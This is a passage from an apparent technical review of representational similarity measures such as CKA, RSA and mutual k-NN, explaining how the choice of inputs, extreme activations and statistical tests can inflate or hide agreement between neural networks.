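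The inputs may explain some of the rest. If the pictures vary strongly in brightness or background colour, untrained networks can easily represent that variation in similar ways, and their score will be higher than on pictures matched in those respects. The three studies differ in layer, score, inputs and choice of models, so their results cannot show how much each contributes. An untrained baseline has to use the same layers, inputs and score as the trained comparison, so a baseline from one study cannot replace a missing one in another.

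## Choosing the inputs on which models are compared

A similarity score compares two models on one set of inputs. CKA, for example, is computed only from two representation matrices, and each row of those matrices depends on an input that a researcher chose. Changing the inputs can take the same two layers from a perfect match to no match, even if the chance level is low and the baselines are sound.

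### Two cues that go together

Suppose model A has a single unit that responds to shape, outputting +1 for round objects and −1 for angular ones. Model B has a single unit that responds to texture, outputting +1 for smooth objects and −1 for rough ones. Neither model encodes the other's cue.

If the inputs are a marble, a billiard ball, a brick and a wooden crate, both units give 1, 1, −1, −1, and CKA is 1. If a tennis ball replaces the billiard ball and a glass tile replaces the crate, model A still gives 1, 1, −1, −1, but model B gives 1, −1, −1, 1, and CKA is 0.

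Most collections fall somewhere in between. Call an object typical if it is round and smooth or angular and rough. If half the objects are round, and a share *q* of both the round and the angular ones is typical, the two units have a correlation of 2*q* − 1. CKA is the square of that:

| Typical objects | CKA |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.00 |

A permutation test doesn't detect the problem. With 1,000 objects, 75% of them typical, the chance level is 0.001 and the test easily rejects the null. This rejection is correct, because the two units depend on each other through the objects. An untrained baseline doesn't help either, since both models learned their cue, and regressing out pixel similarity helps only if the pixels follow the same division. Telling these models apart requires showing them tennis balls and glass tiles.

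### Networks that rely on a single pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call it a "mimic effect" when the stimuli produce a high RSA score between systems that use different features. They call the change in score from one set of stimuli to another a "modulation effect".

Their first demonstration used no networks. They drew 100 points in a plane, in two clusters, and compared a system that measures the similarity of two points by the straight-line distance between them with one that uses the angle between them as seen from the origin. With clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1), points that are far apart also lie in different directions, and the two systems' similarity tables correlated strongly. With clusters centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are just as far apart but lie in the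 same direction, and the correlation was low.

The second study used VGG-16, a standard image network. One copy learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Another learned from the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class. Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart in the image. The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel, with perfect accuracy when it was present and near-chance accuracy when it was absent.

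On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's class distances. On unmodified photographs, the score was low for every version of the pixel network.

The test images make this result less surprising. Dujmović and colleagues used the five images in each class that were closest to the class's average activation pattern. Only 100 of the 1,225 pairs among these fifty images lie within a class, so the score almost entirely measured the arrangement of the ten classes, which they had built into the pixel positions.

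They got the same result with brain recordings. They started with 3,200 images in eight categories that other researchers had shown to two macaques. They added a small white patch to each image, placing the patches to match the distances between categories in inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied only on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet did.

The fourth study partly answers the objection that confounds in nature aren't arranged to fit a monkey's brain. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, following only the category hierarchy: pixels for animate things were close together, and within those, pixels for faces were close together. On 92 test images, the resulting networks matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels did worse. Any feature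 that follows the category hierarchy could therefore produce a high score. Dogs and cats, for instance, probably resemble each other more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as in shape.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are "not just possible but also probable". Their studies show that such mistakes are possible, but not how often natural features follow the hierarchy closely enough to cause them. They also concede that they cannot tell whether such confounds explain any published result.

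The pixel network and the ordinary one arrange the inputs similarly only when the images contain the pixel. One could also reply that this arrangement is the representation, so the two networks really do represent those images alike. Even then, a universality claim would be of little use if it held only for images with the pixel.

### What carries over to another dataset

The pixel networks are an extreme case. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of dataset matters for ordinary vision models. They used 64 models and 23 image datasets, including everyday photographs, textures, aircraft and medical images. For each dataset, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores, and then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets.

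The mean correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so on average the scores on one dataset account for a little under 60% of the variance in the scores on another. If models A and B are more alike than A and C on one dataset, the same will often be true on another, but with many exceptions.

A correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If every pair of models scored 0.3 lower on a second dataset, the correlation would still be 1. The result therefore gives some support for expecting a ranking of model pairs to hold on another dataset, but none for expecting a particular value, such as a CKA of 0.8, to hold. Ciernik and colleagues write in their conclusion that pairwise similarities "rarely transfer from one dataset to another", which fits the values better than the rankings.

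The training objective affected the stability of the rankings most. Architecture mattered little, and model size somewhat more. Rankings were most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least stable when image classifiers were compared with models trained on captioned images. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions teach a model features for particular categories, and that these features fit poorly when a dataset lacks those categories.

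The effect of the training objective is hard to isolate, however. Only caption-trained models were trained on the very largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were classifiers. Ciernik and colleagues also took the self-supervised models' features from the average pooling layer, which they say may be further from the model's task than the layers they used for the other models.

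Model comparisons on some datasets, notably the aircraft photographs and the medical images, agreed with those on hardly any of the other datasets. So a comparison on everyday photographs is weak evidence about how two models compare on tissue slides.

Support for the claim that agreement grows with capability also depends on the dataset. Ciernik and colleagues found that on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy had similar representations, and no pairs of accurate models had dissimilar ones. They found many such pairs on ImageNet.

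### Captions and common words

Comparisons between vision and language models depend on the captions as well as the images. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several collections of captioned images, using mutual k-NN with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. It then correlates the scores with the language models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

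| Collection | Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | short, machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT | short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI | long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened | about 10% of the original length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

A study using only one of these collections would have reached a conclusion that depended on its choice, because the trend was strong on DOCCI but not clear on CC3M. Differences in chance level don't explain this, because the DOCCI correlation was still 0.66 after calibration. With 21 models, though, both correlations are uncertain, and the usual 95% intervals are −0.19 to 0.62 for CC3M and 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. Using the same models on both collections makes a difference easier to detect than these overlapping intervals suggest, but several models come from the same families,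 so they provide less evidence than 21 independent models would.

Herbst and colleagues attribute the stronger trend to clean, informative captions. The trend survived when they shortened the captions and kept the same images, which is good evidence that length alone is not the reason. Shortening lowered the similarity scores but left the order of the model pairs largely unchanged. It is less certain that the captions are the reason at all, because DOCCI's images also differ from those in WIT and CC3M. Writing detailed new captions for the WIT images would settle this.

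The choice of words used to compare models can raise or lower their similarity score. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) sorted English words by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models in windows of 500 words. The models shared more nearest neighbours among common words than among rare ones. Chance level was 10/499, or 0.02, in every window, so it cannot account for the difference. The scores fell roughly linearly as 1/√*f* increased, where *f* is a word's frequency. Estimation errors shrink in the same way as data accumulate, so Bangachev and colleagues attribute the pattern to noise, because a model has seen rare words less often and places them less precisely.

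Rare words also split into more tokens, and a list of common words contains more pronouns and prepositions. But the trend held when Bangachev and colleagues used only words that are a single token in every model, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. Two papers comparing the same models could therefore report different scores only because one used a children's vocabulary and the other a medical dictionary.

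### Shuffling within categories

In many of these cases, the models agree on a coarse division of the inputs, and the question is whether they agree on anything else. The within-category shuffle tests this by permuting model B's rows only among inputs with the same label. Every shuffle preserves agreement about the labels, so only finer agreement can raise the observed score above the null.

The four-input toy models are too few for a useful test, so take 40 inputs, 20 animals and 20 vehicles. As before, unit 1 in both models is +2 for animals and −2 for vehicles. Unit 2 is +1 for half of each category and −1 for the other half, and the two models' second units match on 24 of the 40 inputs, where 20 would be expected by chance. The columns for unit 1 have an inner product of 160, those for unit 2 have 24 − 16 = 8, and the mixed products are zero:

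$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{160^2+8^2}{160^2+40^2}=\frac{25{,}664}{27{,}200}=0.944$$

| | Free shuffle | Within-category shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Average score under the null | 0.038 | 0.943 |
| Observed score | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| p-value | 0.001 with 999 shuffles | 0.35 |

In the free shuffle, a score this high requires all 20 animals to trade places only with animals, or all 20 only with vehicles. That happens in about one in 69 billion orders, so in practice no shuffle will reach it. In the within-category shuffle, the category's contribution stays at its full 160², and only the 8² can vary. About a third of these shuffles score at least this high, so there is no evidence that the models share anything beyond the distinction between animals and vehicles.

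For a p-value below 0.05, the second units would have to match on at least 28 inputs (or on 12 or fewer, since CKA ignores sign). CKA would then be 0.951. The difference between no evidence and significant evidence of finer agreement is only 0.007 in CKA, too small to notice in a plot. Subtracting each category's average activations from its rows before computing CKA makes the finer agreement visible. This leaves only unit 2 in each model, and CKA drops to 0.04. The p-value is still 0.35 in this example, though in general it may change a little.

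A within-category shuffle would probably also have exposed the pixel networks. The pixel was in the same place for every image of a class, so it could not make the differences between the network's representations of those images match the differences in an ordinary network.

The labels determine what the test can show. Shuffling within "animal" tests for agreement beyond the division between animals and vehicles, but two models can pass just because both separate dogs from birds. An older study of human vision shows how a subset can contain a further division like this. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared activity in human inferior temporal cortex with people's judgments of how similar objects are. Shared categories alone could produce a correlation over all objects, so it repeated the test within subsets. The correlation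 was highest, at 0.60, within pictures of humans, but that subset contained both faces and bodies. When these were tested separately, the correlation was significant within bodies but not within faces. The division between faces and bodies therefore probably doesn't explain all of the 0.60, but it may explain much of it.

Passing a restricted shuffle also doesn't show that the finer agreement is learned or meaningful. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, showed vision models pictures of 1,561 written words, names and made-up words, and compared their representations with those of text and speech models. Longer words look longer and take longer to say, so the researchers shuffled words only among others of the same length. Every comparison exceeded this null, including those with an untrained vision network.

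Spelling, like word length, affects how a word looks and sounds. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that the shuffle did not control for spelling, so spelling could still raise the observed score. The vision model MAE-H grouped nouns by meaning no better than the untrained network did, yet its CKA with another image model, SigLIP2-B, was 0.54, higher than the 0.48 for DINOv3-7B, which did group words by meaning. An untrained baseline is therefore as necessary with a within-category shuffle as with a free one.

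The method needs several inputs per label. With one photograph from each of 1,000 classes, it leaves every row in place, so there is nothing to test. Researchers should instead use fewer classes, with perhaps 20 or more images in each. They can also compute a score within each class and average the results, as *Back into Plato's Cave* does with RSA on ImageNet.

### Selecting and resampling inputs

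The simplest protection against an unlucky choice of dataset is to use several and report each score separately, because an average would hide how much the score depends on the dataset. At least one dataset should differ in kind from the others, as the aircraft photographs and medical images did for Ciernik and colleagues. Researchers should choose the datasets before they see any scores.

If two cues, such as texture and shape, always go together in a set of photographs, adding more photographs of the same sort won't separate them. When there is a specific rival explanation, the inputs should break that link, for example by including equal numbers of smooth angular objects and rough round ones. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend "controversial stimuli", inputs designed so that the models make different predictions.

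Another way to find such inputs is to score agreement one input at a time. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) first fits a linear map from each model into a shared space. For each new input, it then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of each pair of models in that space and averages over the pairs. The models differ on the inputs with low averages. A researcher who selects inputs this way has to score the models on fresh inputs of the same kind, because the selected ones will give a low score by construction.

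A single score also needs an interval. The standard method is the bootstrap, which draws *n* inputs at random from the *n* available, allowing repeats, computes the score, and does this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate interval for the score on new inputs from the same source. Permutation tests don't provide this interval, since they estimate how unrelated models would score. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses both methods. It shuffles stimulus labels to test for a relationship and resamples stimuli to compute error bars.

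Each draw must sample whole inputs rather than pairs of inputs. A thousand inputs give 499,500 distances, but each input appears in 999 of them, so one unusual input affects all 999. Treating the distances as independent would give a weak RSA correlation a standard error of about 0.0014, which is usually far too small.

Repeated inputs also make two models appear to agree, because copies of the same input are at distance zero from each other in both models. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) leaves out all comparisons of an input with itself, and its simulations confirm that this gives a good estimate of the variation between samples.

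The copies are a small share of all pairs in RSA, but they greatly inflate neighbour scores. About 63% of the rows in a bootstrap sample have at least one copy elsewhere in the sample, so two unrelated models would score about 0.63 with *k* = 1. With ten neighbours, the copies add about 0.10, which is ten times the chance level for 1,024 inputs. In CKA, the copies roughly double the upward bias from the diagonal, and debiased CKA removes only the half that was there before resampling. Programs that compute these scores should also exclude copies, or draw smaller samples without repeats and adjust the width of the interval for the smaller size.

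If the claim is about a kind of network, and not just about the ones at hand, the training runs need resampling too. Suppose a researcher compares ten runs of one architecture with the same reference model. Resampling runs and inputs together overstates the variance, because it counts the noise specific to each combination of run and input three times. Schütt and colleagues derived a correction for human subjects and stimuli that applies to any two such factors:

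$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{inputs}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

The first two terms come from resampling one factor at a time, and the last comes from resampling both. Each of the first two contains the noise once, but their weights in the formula bring the count to four. Subtracting the last term removes three of these, so the total includes the noise once.

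None of these intervals accounts for the effect of changing the dataset. If every round object in a collection is smooth and every angular one is rough, the shape model and the texture model will have a CKA of 1 in every bootstrap sample that contains both kinds. The interval will have zero width, even though CKA could fall to 0 if the collection also included tennis balls (round and rough) and glass tiles (angular and smooth).

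The number of inputs also affects the score, so it helps to plot the score for, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 inputs from the same source. Ordinary CKA usually falls as inputs are added, because its bias shrinks. Once the curve flattens, more inputs will change the score little. Ciernik and colleagues found that a diverse subset of 10,000 images was enough to estimate linear CKA on a collection the size of ImageNet.

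If *k* stays fixed, the mutual k-NN score may never level off as inputs are added. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so a high score on the larger set requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues prove that each input's neighbourhood shrinks as inputs are added, and they attribute at least part of the fall that *Back into Plato's Cave* found in larger collections to this change of scale. A mutual k-NN score can therefore be interpreted only alongside *k* and the number of inputs, *n*. It is better to plot two curves, one with *k* fixed, which tests finer agreement as inputs are added, and one with *k* held at 1% of *n*, which tests agreement at the same coarseness throughout.

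## Finding out whether a few inputs or directions carry the score

Even on a well-chosen dataset, one input in thousands can determine linear CKA, which multiplies matching entries from two models' tables of inner products between inputs. If an input's activation vector is 20 times the usual length, its inner product with itself is 400 times the usual size. If this happens in both models, the product of those two entries is 160,000 times the usual size. An extreme input can create an apparent match if it is extreme in both models, or hide a real one if it is extreme in only one.

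### An extreme input in one model

Take a representation matrix *X* and make a copy in which all inputs outside some subset *S* move a distance *c* in one fixed direction. Davari and colleagues prove that as *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\beta_X}$$

Here ρ is the share of inputs in *S*, $\bar x_S$ is their mean activation vector, $\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length of all activation vectors, and $\beta_X$ is the participation ratio. Centering removes any shift common to all inputs, so shifting *S* has the same effect as shifting all the other inputs by the same amount in the opposite direction.

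When *c* is very large, the copy's similarity table consists almost entirely of the split between *S* and the other inputs, so the limit is the CKA between *X* and that one contrast. The first factor is small when *S* is small, because a contrast between a few inputs and all the others is usually a minor part of *X*. The second factor measures how far *S* already was from the centre. The third is larger when the variance of *X* is spread over many directions, because no single direction then dominates the original table and the contrast makes up a larger part of it.

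Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, *S* is a single input of average length, and the participation ratio is 25. The limit is then (1/9,999) · 1 · 5, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another. This is exactly the chance level under row permutation, because the copy's participation ratio has fallen to 1, so a permutation test would not detect the match either.

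The limit can also be high. In toy model A, moving the vehicles further from the animals gives a limit of 1 · (4/5) · 1.21 ≈ 0.97, because the model already separated the two groups.

A single input also has to move a long way to lower CKA much. In the example with 10,000 inputs, moving one input 10 times the typical vector length in a direction that the other inputs don't use leaves CKA at 0.999. Moving it 45 times the typical length lowers CKA to 0.70, and 100 times lowers it to 0.20.

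### The same extreme input in both models

Suppose one input produces very large activations in two models that otherwise have nothing in common. As these activations grow, each model's centered similarity table approaches a multiple of $ee^\top$, where *e* is 1 − 1/*n* for the extreme input and −1/*n* for every other input. Two tables that differ only by a constant factor have a CKA of 1, so the score approaches 1 regardless of how the models represent the other inputs.

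If a row permutation moves model B's extreme input to another row, B's table approaches $ff^\top$ instead, where *f* has its large entry in that row. The inner product of *e* and *f* is −1/*n*, and each has a squared length of (*n* − 1)/*n*. CKA then approaches

$$\frac{(e^\top f)^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2\,\lVert f\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}$$

Only one shuffle in *n* keeps the two extreme inputs together. With 1,000 inputs, the observed and calibrated scores are both about 1, nearly all shuffled scores are about 0.000001, and the p-value is about 0.001 with enough shuffles. Rejecting the null is correct, since two unrelated models would rarely react most strongly to the same input. But the result gives no information about the other 999 inputs.

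The shared input doesn't have to be very extreme to have this effect. In the table below, the two models' activations on the other 999 inputs are unrelated. These activation vectors have length 1 and spread evenly over 25 directions. The extreme input lies in a direction of its own.

| Length of the shared input | Its share of each model's variance | Linear CKA | Linear CKA after a shuffle that separates the extremes |
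|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 29% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.95 | below 0.01 |

Debiased CKA avoids the problem when there is only one such input, because it leaves out the comparison of each input with itself. It doesn't help when two extreme inputs point in the same direction, because it still includes their inner product with each other. With two shared inputs of length 20, debiased CKA would be about 0.89.

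### Dominant images in large networks

Extreme inputs can arise in ordinary training. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported that large image networks often contain long runs of consecutive layers with very similar representations, which appear as a solid block in a plot of CKA between all pairs of layers. The first principal component accounts for a large share of the variance in these layers, and removing it greatly weakened the block.

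Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this component to a small group of images. They projected each test image's activations onto it and found that a few projections were orders of magnitude larger than the median. The images with these extreme projections had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but different starting weights. Plain blue pictures activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while plain white pictures had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

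When Nguyen and colleagues removed the most extreme 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. They used the same unbiased estimator as debiased CKA, but the block still appeared because each network had several extreme images whose representations pointed in similar directions. In one batch of 128 images, a wide network had 14 such images and a deep one had two.

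Consecutive layers within a network have the same extreme images, so CKA between them is high. Different networks can have different extreme images, which lowers CKA even if the networks agree on most other images. A low score between two large networks is therefore weak evidence against universality until someone recomputes it without either network's extreme images.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component exceeded 20% of a layer's variance. The block disappeared, and separately trained networks became more similar. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy. A 110-layer network scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.3% without it, so the strong reaction to certain backgrounds wasn't necessary for good performance. But the penalty changes what the networks learn, so this experiment can't show how much the original networks already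 agreed on the other images.

### Changing CKA on purpose

Davari and colleagues first tested their theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away in a random direction. The arrangement of points within each cube stayed the same, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 for these cubes.

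They then took the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved all the images of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered versions fell to about zero, although one linear classifier could still classify both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had the same effect, but the image had to move much farther.

They trained networks to produce a chosen pattern of CKA between layers while keeping the outputs close to those of the original network.

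| Target for CKA between layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Original network, no target | 85.9% |
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Davari and colleagues also produced CKA maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies of 85.3% to 85.7%. Average accuracy on corrupted images also barely changed in the networks trained toward high or low CKA targets. In the last hidden layer of the network trained for high CKA everywhere, part of one class had moved far away from all the other images, which is the displacement described in the theorem, although nobody had specified it in training.

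The experiments show that CKA between layers can change drastically while a network's behaviour hardly changes, but they don't show that this happens in most comparisons. Davari and colleagues write that it is "not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA" and that some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They advise most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with models downloaded from the internet, and recommend using several similarity scores. The fall in CKA in these experiments was reasonable, because CKA measures the arrangement of inputs and that arrangement did change. But this also means that a low CKA is not enough to conclude that two networks work differently.

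### Why CKA gives so much weight to large directions

Extreme inputs affect CKA so much because it squares variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares CKA with normalized Bures similarity (NBS), a form of Procrustes similarity. NBS is the cosine similarity between two representation matrices after the rotation that best aligns them. It sums the singular values of $X^\top Y$, whereas CKA sums their squares.

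To see the consequence, take a representation matrix and replace its *k*-th principal component with noise of the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance of the *i*-th component, the scores between the original and the altered version are approximately

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx 1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

On the toy data, where the models differ only in their second unit, CKA is 0.94 and NBS is 0.80. The gap can be much wider. If one direction holds half the variance, 50 others hold 1% each, and two models share only the first, CKA would be 0.98 and NBS would be 0.50 with unlimited inputs. The shared input of length 20 in the earlier example also affects NBS less, giving about 0.38 instead of 0.81, but that is still well above the 0.13 expected by chance without the extreme input.

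Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and gradually adjusted them to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. With CKA as the target, the adjusted numbers matched the largest component of the recordings first and picked up smaller ones only when the score was already high. For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region that helps control eye movements, the adjusted numbers could reach a CKA near 1 and still be worse than the recordings at encoding whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion. When they optimized CKA and the Procrustes score together on these recordings, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but not the other way round.

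Procrustes is not the better score in general, because giving small directions more weight also gives noise more weight, and the chance level of Procrustes similarity rises with layer width.

### Very large activations in language models

In language models, extreme activations are common and often occur in predictable places. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that in nearly all the models it tested, the first token of a text triggers very large activations in the middle layers, whatever that token is. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step treats it the same way in every text and pushes it in the same direction. Full stops and line breaks can trigger similar activations. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), these activations appear at a particular layer, and the token's activation vector then keeps nearly the same direction across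 later layers and different inputs.

If the rows of a representation matrix are tokens, a high CKA between two language models may mean only that both represent first tokens differently from other tokens. That similarity would be real, but it would not show that the models represent the text similarly.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found inflated CKA scores when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B. Before training, CKA between the two models' middle layers was as high as 0.99, although the models scored 24% and 83% on a mathematics test. The activations are better evidence that the CKA was misleading than this gap in ability, which is not proof. In the five models they examined, the largest unit had an average magnitude 32 to 83 times that of the median unit. When they removed the top 1% of units from both models and recomputed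 CKA, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

The large units may carry useful information. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the activations that the small model had to imitate, its score on the mathematics test fell from 11% to 6%. When the small model also learned from the large model's word predictions, leaving out the large units lowered its score from 56% to 45%. These results are about training, not measurement, but they are a reason to report similarity both with and without the large units.

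Researchers also often compute cosine similarity without centering. A unit that is large for every input then pushes every cosine towards 1, even if its value never changes. Centering would set a constant unit to zero. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes a simple way to find units that dominate cosine similarity, which it calls "rogue dimensions". The method removes the one, three or five units that contribute most to cosine similarity, then correlates the similarities of token pairs before and after the removal. A low correlation means that those few units had largely determined which tokens looked alike.

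The effect varies between comparisons. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which studies how language models represent negation in different languages, found that one unit substantially inflated cosine similarity between languages in two Gemma 3 models. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest unit changed the average similarity by at most 0.002. But Yang and colleagues found a large effect on other measurements of Qwen models, so we can't predict from the model family alone whether a score is inflated.

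A small study, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into both the first-token problem and a puzzling result with CKA. Averaging activations over all tokens, including the first, gave a cosine similarity of about 1 for almost any two words. Leaving out the first token solved this. But in a comparison between Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, the untrained versions looked far more alike than the trained ones on two of three scores:

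| Middle layers of | CKA | Procrustes | Mutual k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained models | about 0.01 | just over 0.1 | between 0.18 and 0.30 |
| untrained models | about 0.81 | 0.95 | at most 0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large units in the trained models. That could explain the low trained scores, since CKA is close to zero when two models have different extreme inputs. The high untrained scores probably have another cause. The study used 24 pairs of words, so it had at most 48 inputs. With that few inputs and layers several hundred units wide, independent random numbers would have a CKA above 0.9. Debiased CKA would show how much of the 0.81 is due to chance.

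### Checks and what they can miss

The most direct check is to compute how much each input contributes to the score. With *K* and *L* as the two centered similarity tables, input *i* has the share

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}$$

The shares add up to 1. In the example with a shared input of length 20, that input's share is over 99%, compared with an average of 0.1%. The same calculation is also needed within each model, using *K* twice and then *L* twice, because an input that is extreme in only one model lowers CKA through the denominator. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the input displaced by 100 times the typical length has a share of about 0.3% between the models but 96% within the altered copy. Looking only at the largest share can miss a group of extreme inputs. Sorting the shares and adding them up helps, because if 14 similar images account for the whole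 score, each has a share of only about 7%.

**Leaving inputs out** shows what the score would be without them. Removing a single input may change little if similar ones remain, so researchers should also remove the most extreme 1% and 10%, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Removing the same number of random inputs shows how much of the change comes from the smaller sample. If the removal rule uses vector lengths in each model separately, an ordinary permutation test on the remaining inputs is still valid. If it uses the shares $s_i$ between models, the removal must be repeated in every shuffle, because those shares depend on the pairing. The bootstrap can also reveal that one input carries the score, because about 37% of bootstrap samples omit that input and the resampled scores then form two separate clusters. After any removal, the new score describes only the remaining inputs, and the models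 may really differ on the removed ones.

Researchers can also keep the extreme inputs and shuffle only the other rows. In the example with the shared input of length 20, most shuffled scores would then be about as high as the observed 0.81, so the extreme input would no longer make the result significant. Similarly, for language models, researchers can shuffle first tokens only among first tokens. These shuffles test for agreement beyond the extreme inputs, but the raw CKA remains inflated.

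**Trimming** limits large values without removing inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* follows Huh and colleagues in capping features at the 95th percentile of activation size before computing mutual k-NN. A cap can change the direction of an activation vector as well as its length, and it may hide a difference in strength that the next layer uses. The choice of percentile can also affect the result, so a report should give the score both with and without trimming.

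Normalizing each input's activation vector to length 1 prevents a long vector from dominating, but it doesn't remove differences in direction. Nguyen and colleagues found that with cosine similarity, their extreme images still formed a group unlike all the others, and removing them still changed the comparison between layers. If one unit is very large for all inputs, normalizing without centering leaves all the vectors pointing almost the same way. Scaling each unit to variance 1 deals with large units, but it also enlarges units that are mostly noise and makes the score change when a model's activations are rotated.

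**Removing the top components** works when one direction dominates across many inputs and no single input stands out. Plotting the score after removing zero, one, two, five and ten components from each model is more informative than picking one number. However, removing the largest component may discard what the models learned, such as the toy models' distinction between animals and vehicles. A high score also doesn't guarantee that both models have the low-variance components needed for accuracy.

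**Comparing scores with different weightings** doesn't require deciding what to remove. With 1,000 inputs, one input that is extreme in both models affects only 0.2% of the distances in RSA and raises a rank correlation by about 0.006 at most. It also has little effect on mutual k-NN with Euclidean distance, because an input far from all the others is rarely among their nearest neighbours. A high CKA with low RSA and mutual k-NN therefore suggests that a few inputs may be responsible for the high CKA, provided that chance levels don't explain the difference. But all of these scores can be high if both models have one large direction along which every input varies, such as image brightness. Leaving inputs out won't reveal this problem, because no single input is extreme, but removing the top component will.

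## Checking that the score detects similarity that matters

A score that returned zero for every pair of models would never give a false positive, but it would also never detect similarity. Real scores can have a milder version of this problem if they hardly change when two models differ in the respect a researcher cares about. A null distribution cannot reveal this because it describes only unrelated models. To test for it, researchers need pairs of representations whose similarity or difference they already know.

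### Power, positive controls and noise ceilings

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when a given degree of similarity exists. Suppose each model has one unit and the two units have a correlation of 0.2, which gives a CKA of 0.04. A permutation test at the 5% level detects this similarity about 28% of the time with 50 inputs, 51% with 100 and 81% with 200. A non-significant result from 50 inputs is therefore very weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

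A positive control is a pair of representations known to be alike. The simplest is a model and a rotated copy of itself, but linear CKA scores that pair 1 by construction, so this control mainly tests whether the code is correct. More demanding controls are two networks that differ only in their random starting weights (their seed), or a network and a copy with a known amount of noise.

A noise ceiling is the highest score one can expect from imperfect measurements. Neuroscientists need one because two recordings of the same brain never agree completely. If repeated measurements of one table of distances correlate at 0.5, and those of another at 0.8, then the two measured tables would correlate at only √(0.5 · 0.8), or 0.63, even if the true tables were identical. Most networks give the same activations every time they run on the same input, so researchers often use the score between two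 training runs as the upper reference instead. A network and a lightly fine-tuned copy can score higher, so this reference isn't a strict maximum.

With a chance level *c* and an upper reference *u*, a score *s* has a scale:

$$\frac{s-c}{u-c}$$

If *s* is 0.45, *c* is 0.15 and *u* is 0.75, the result is 0.5, or halfway from chance to the similarity of two training runs. The formula also shows when a score has little usable range. If *c* is 0.89 and *u* is 0.95, the range is only 0.06, so small errors in either value can greatly change the result.

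### Matching layers across training runs

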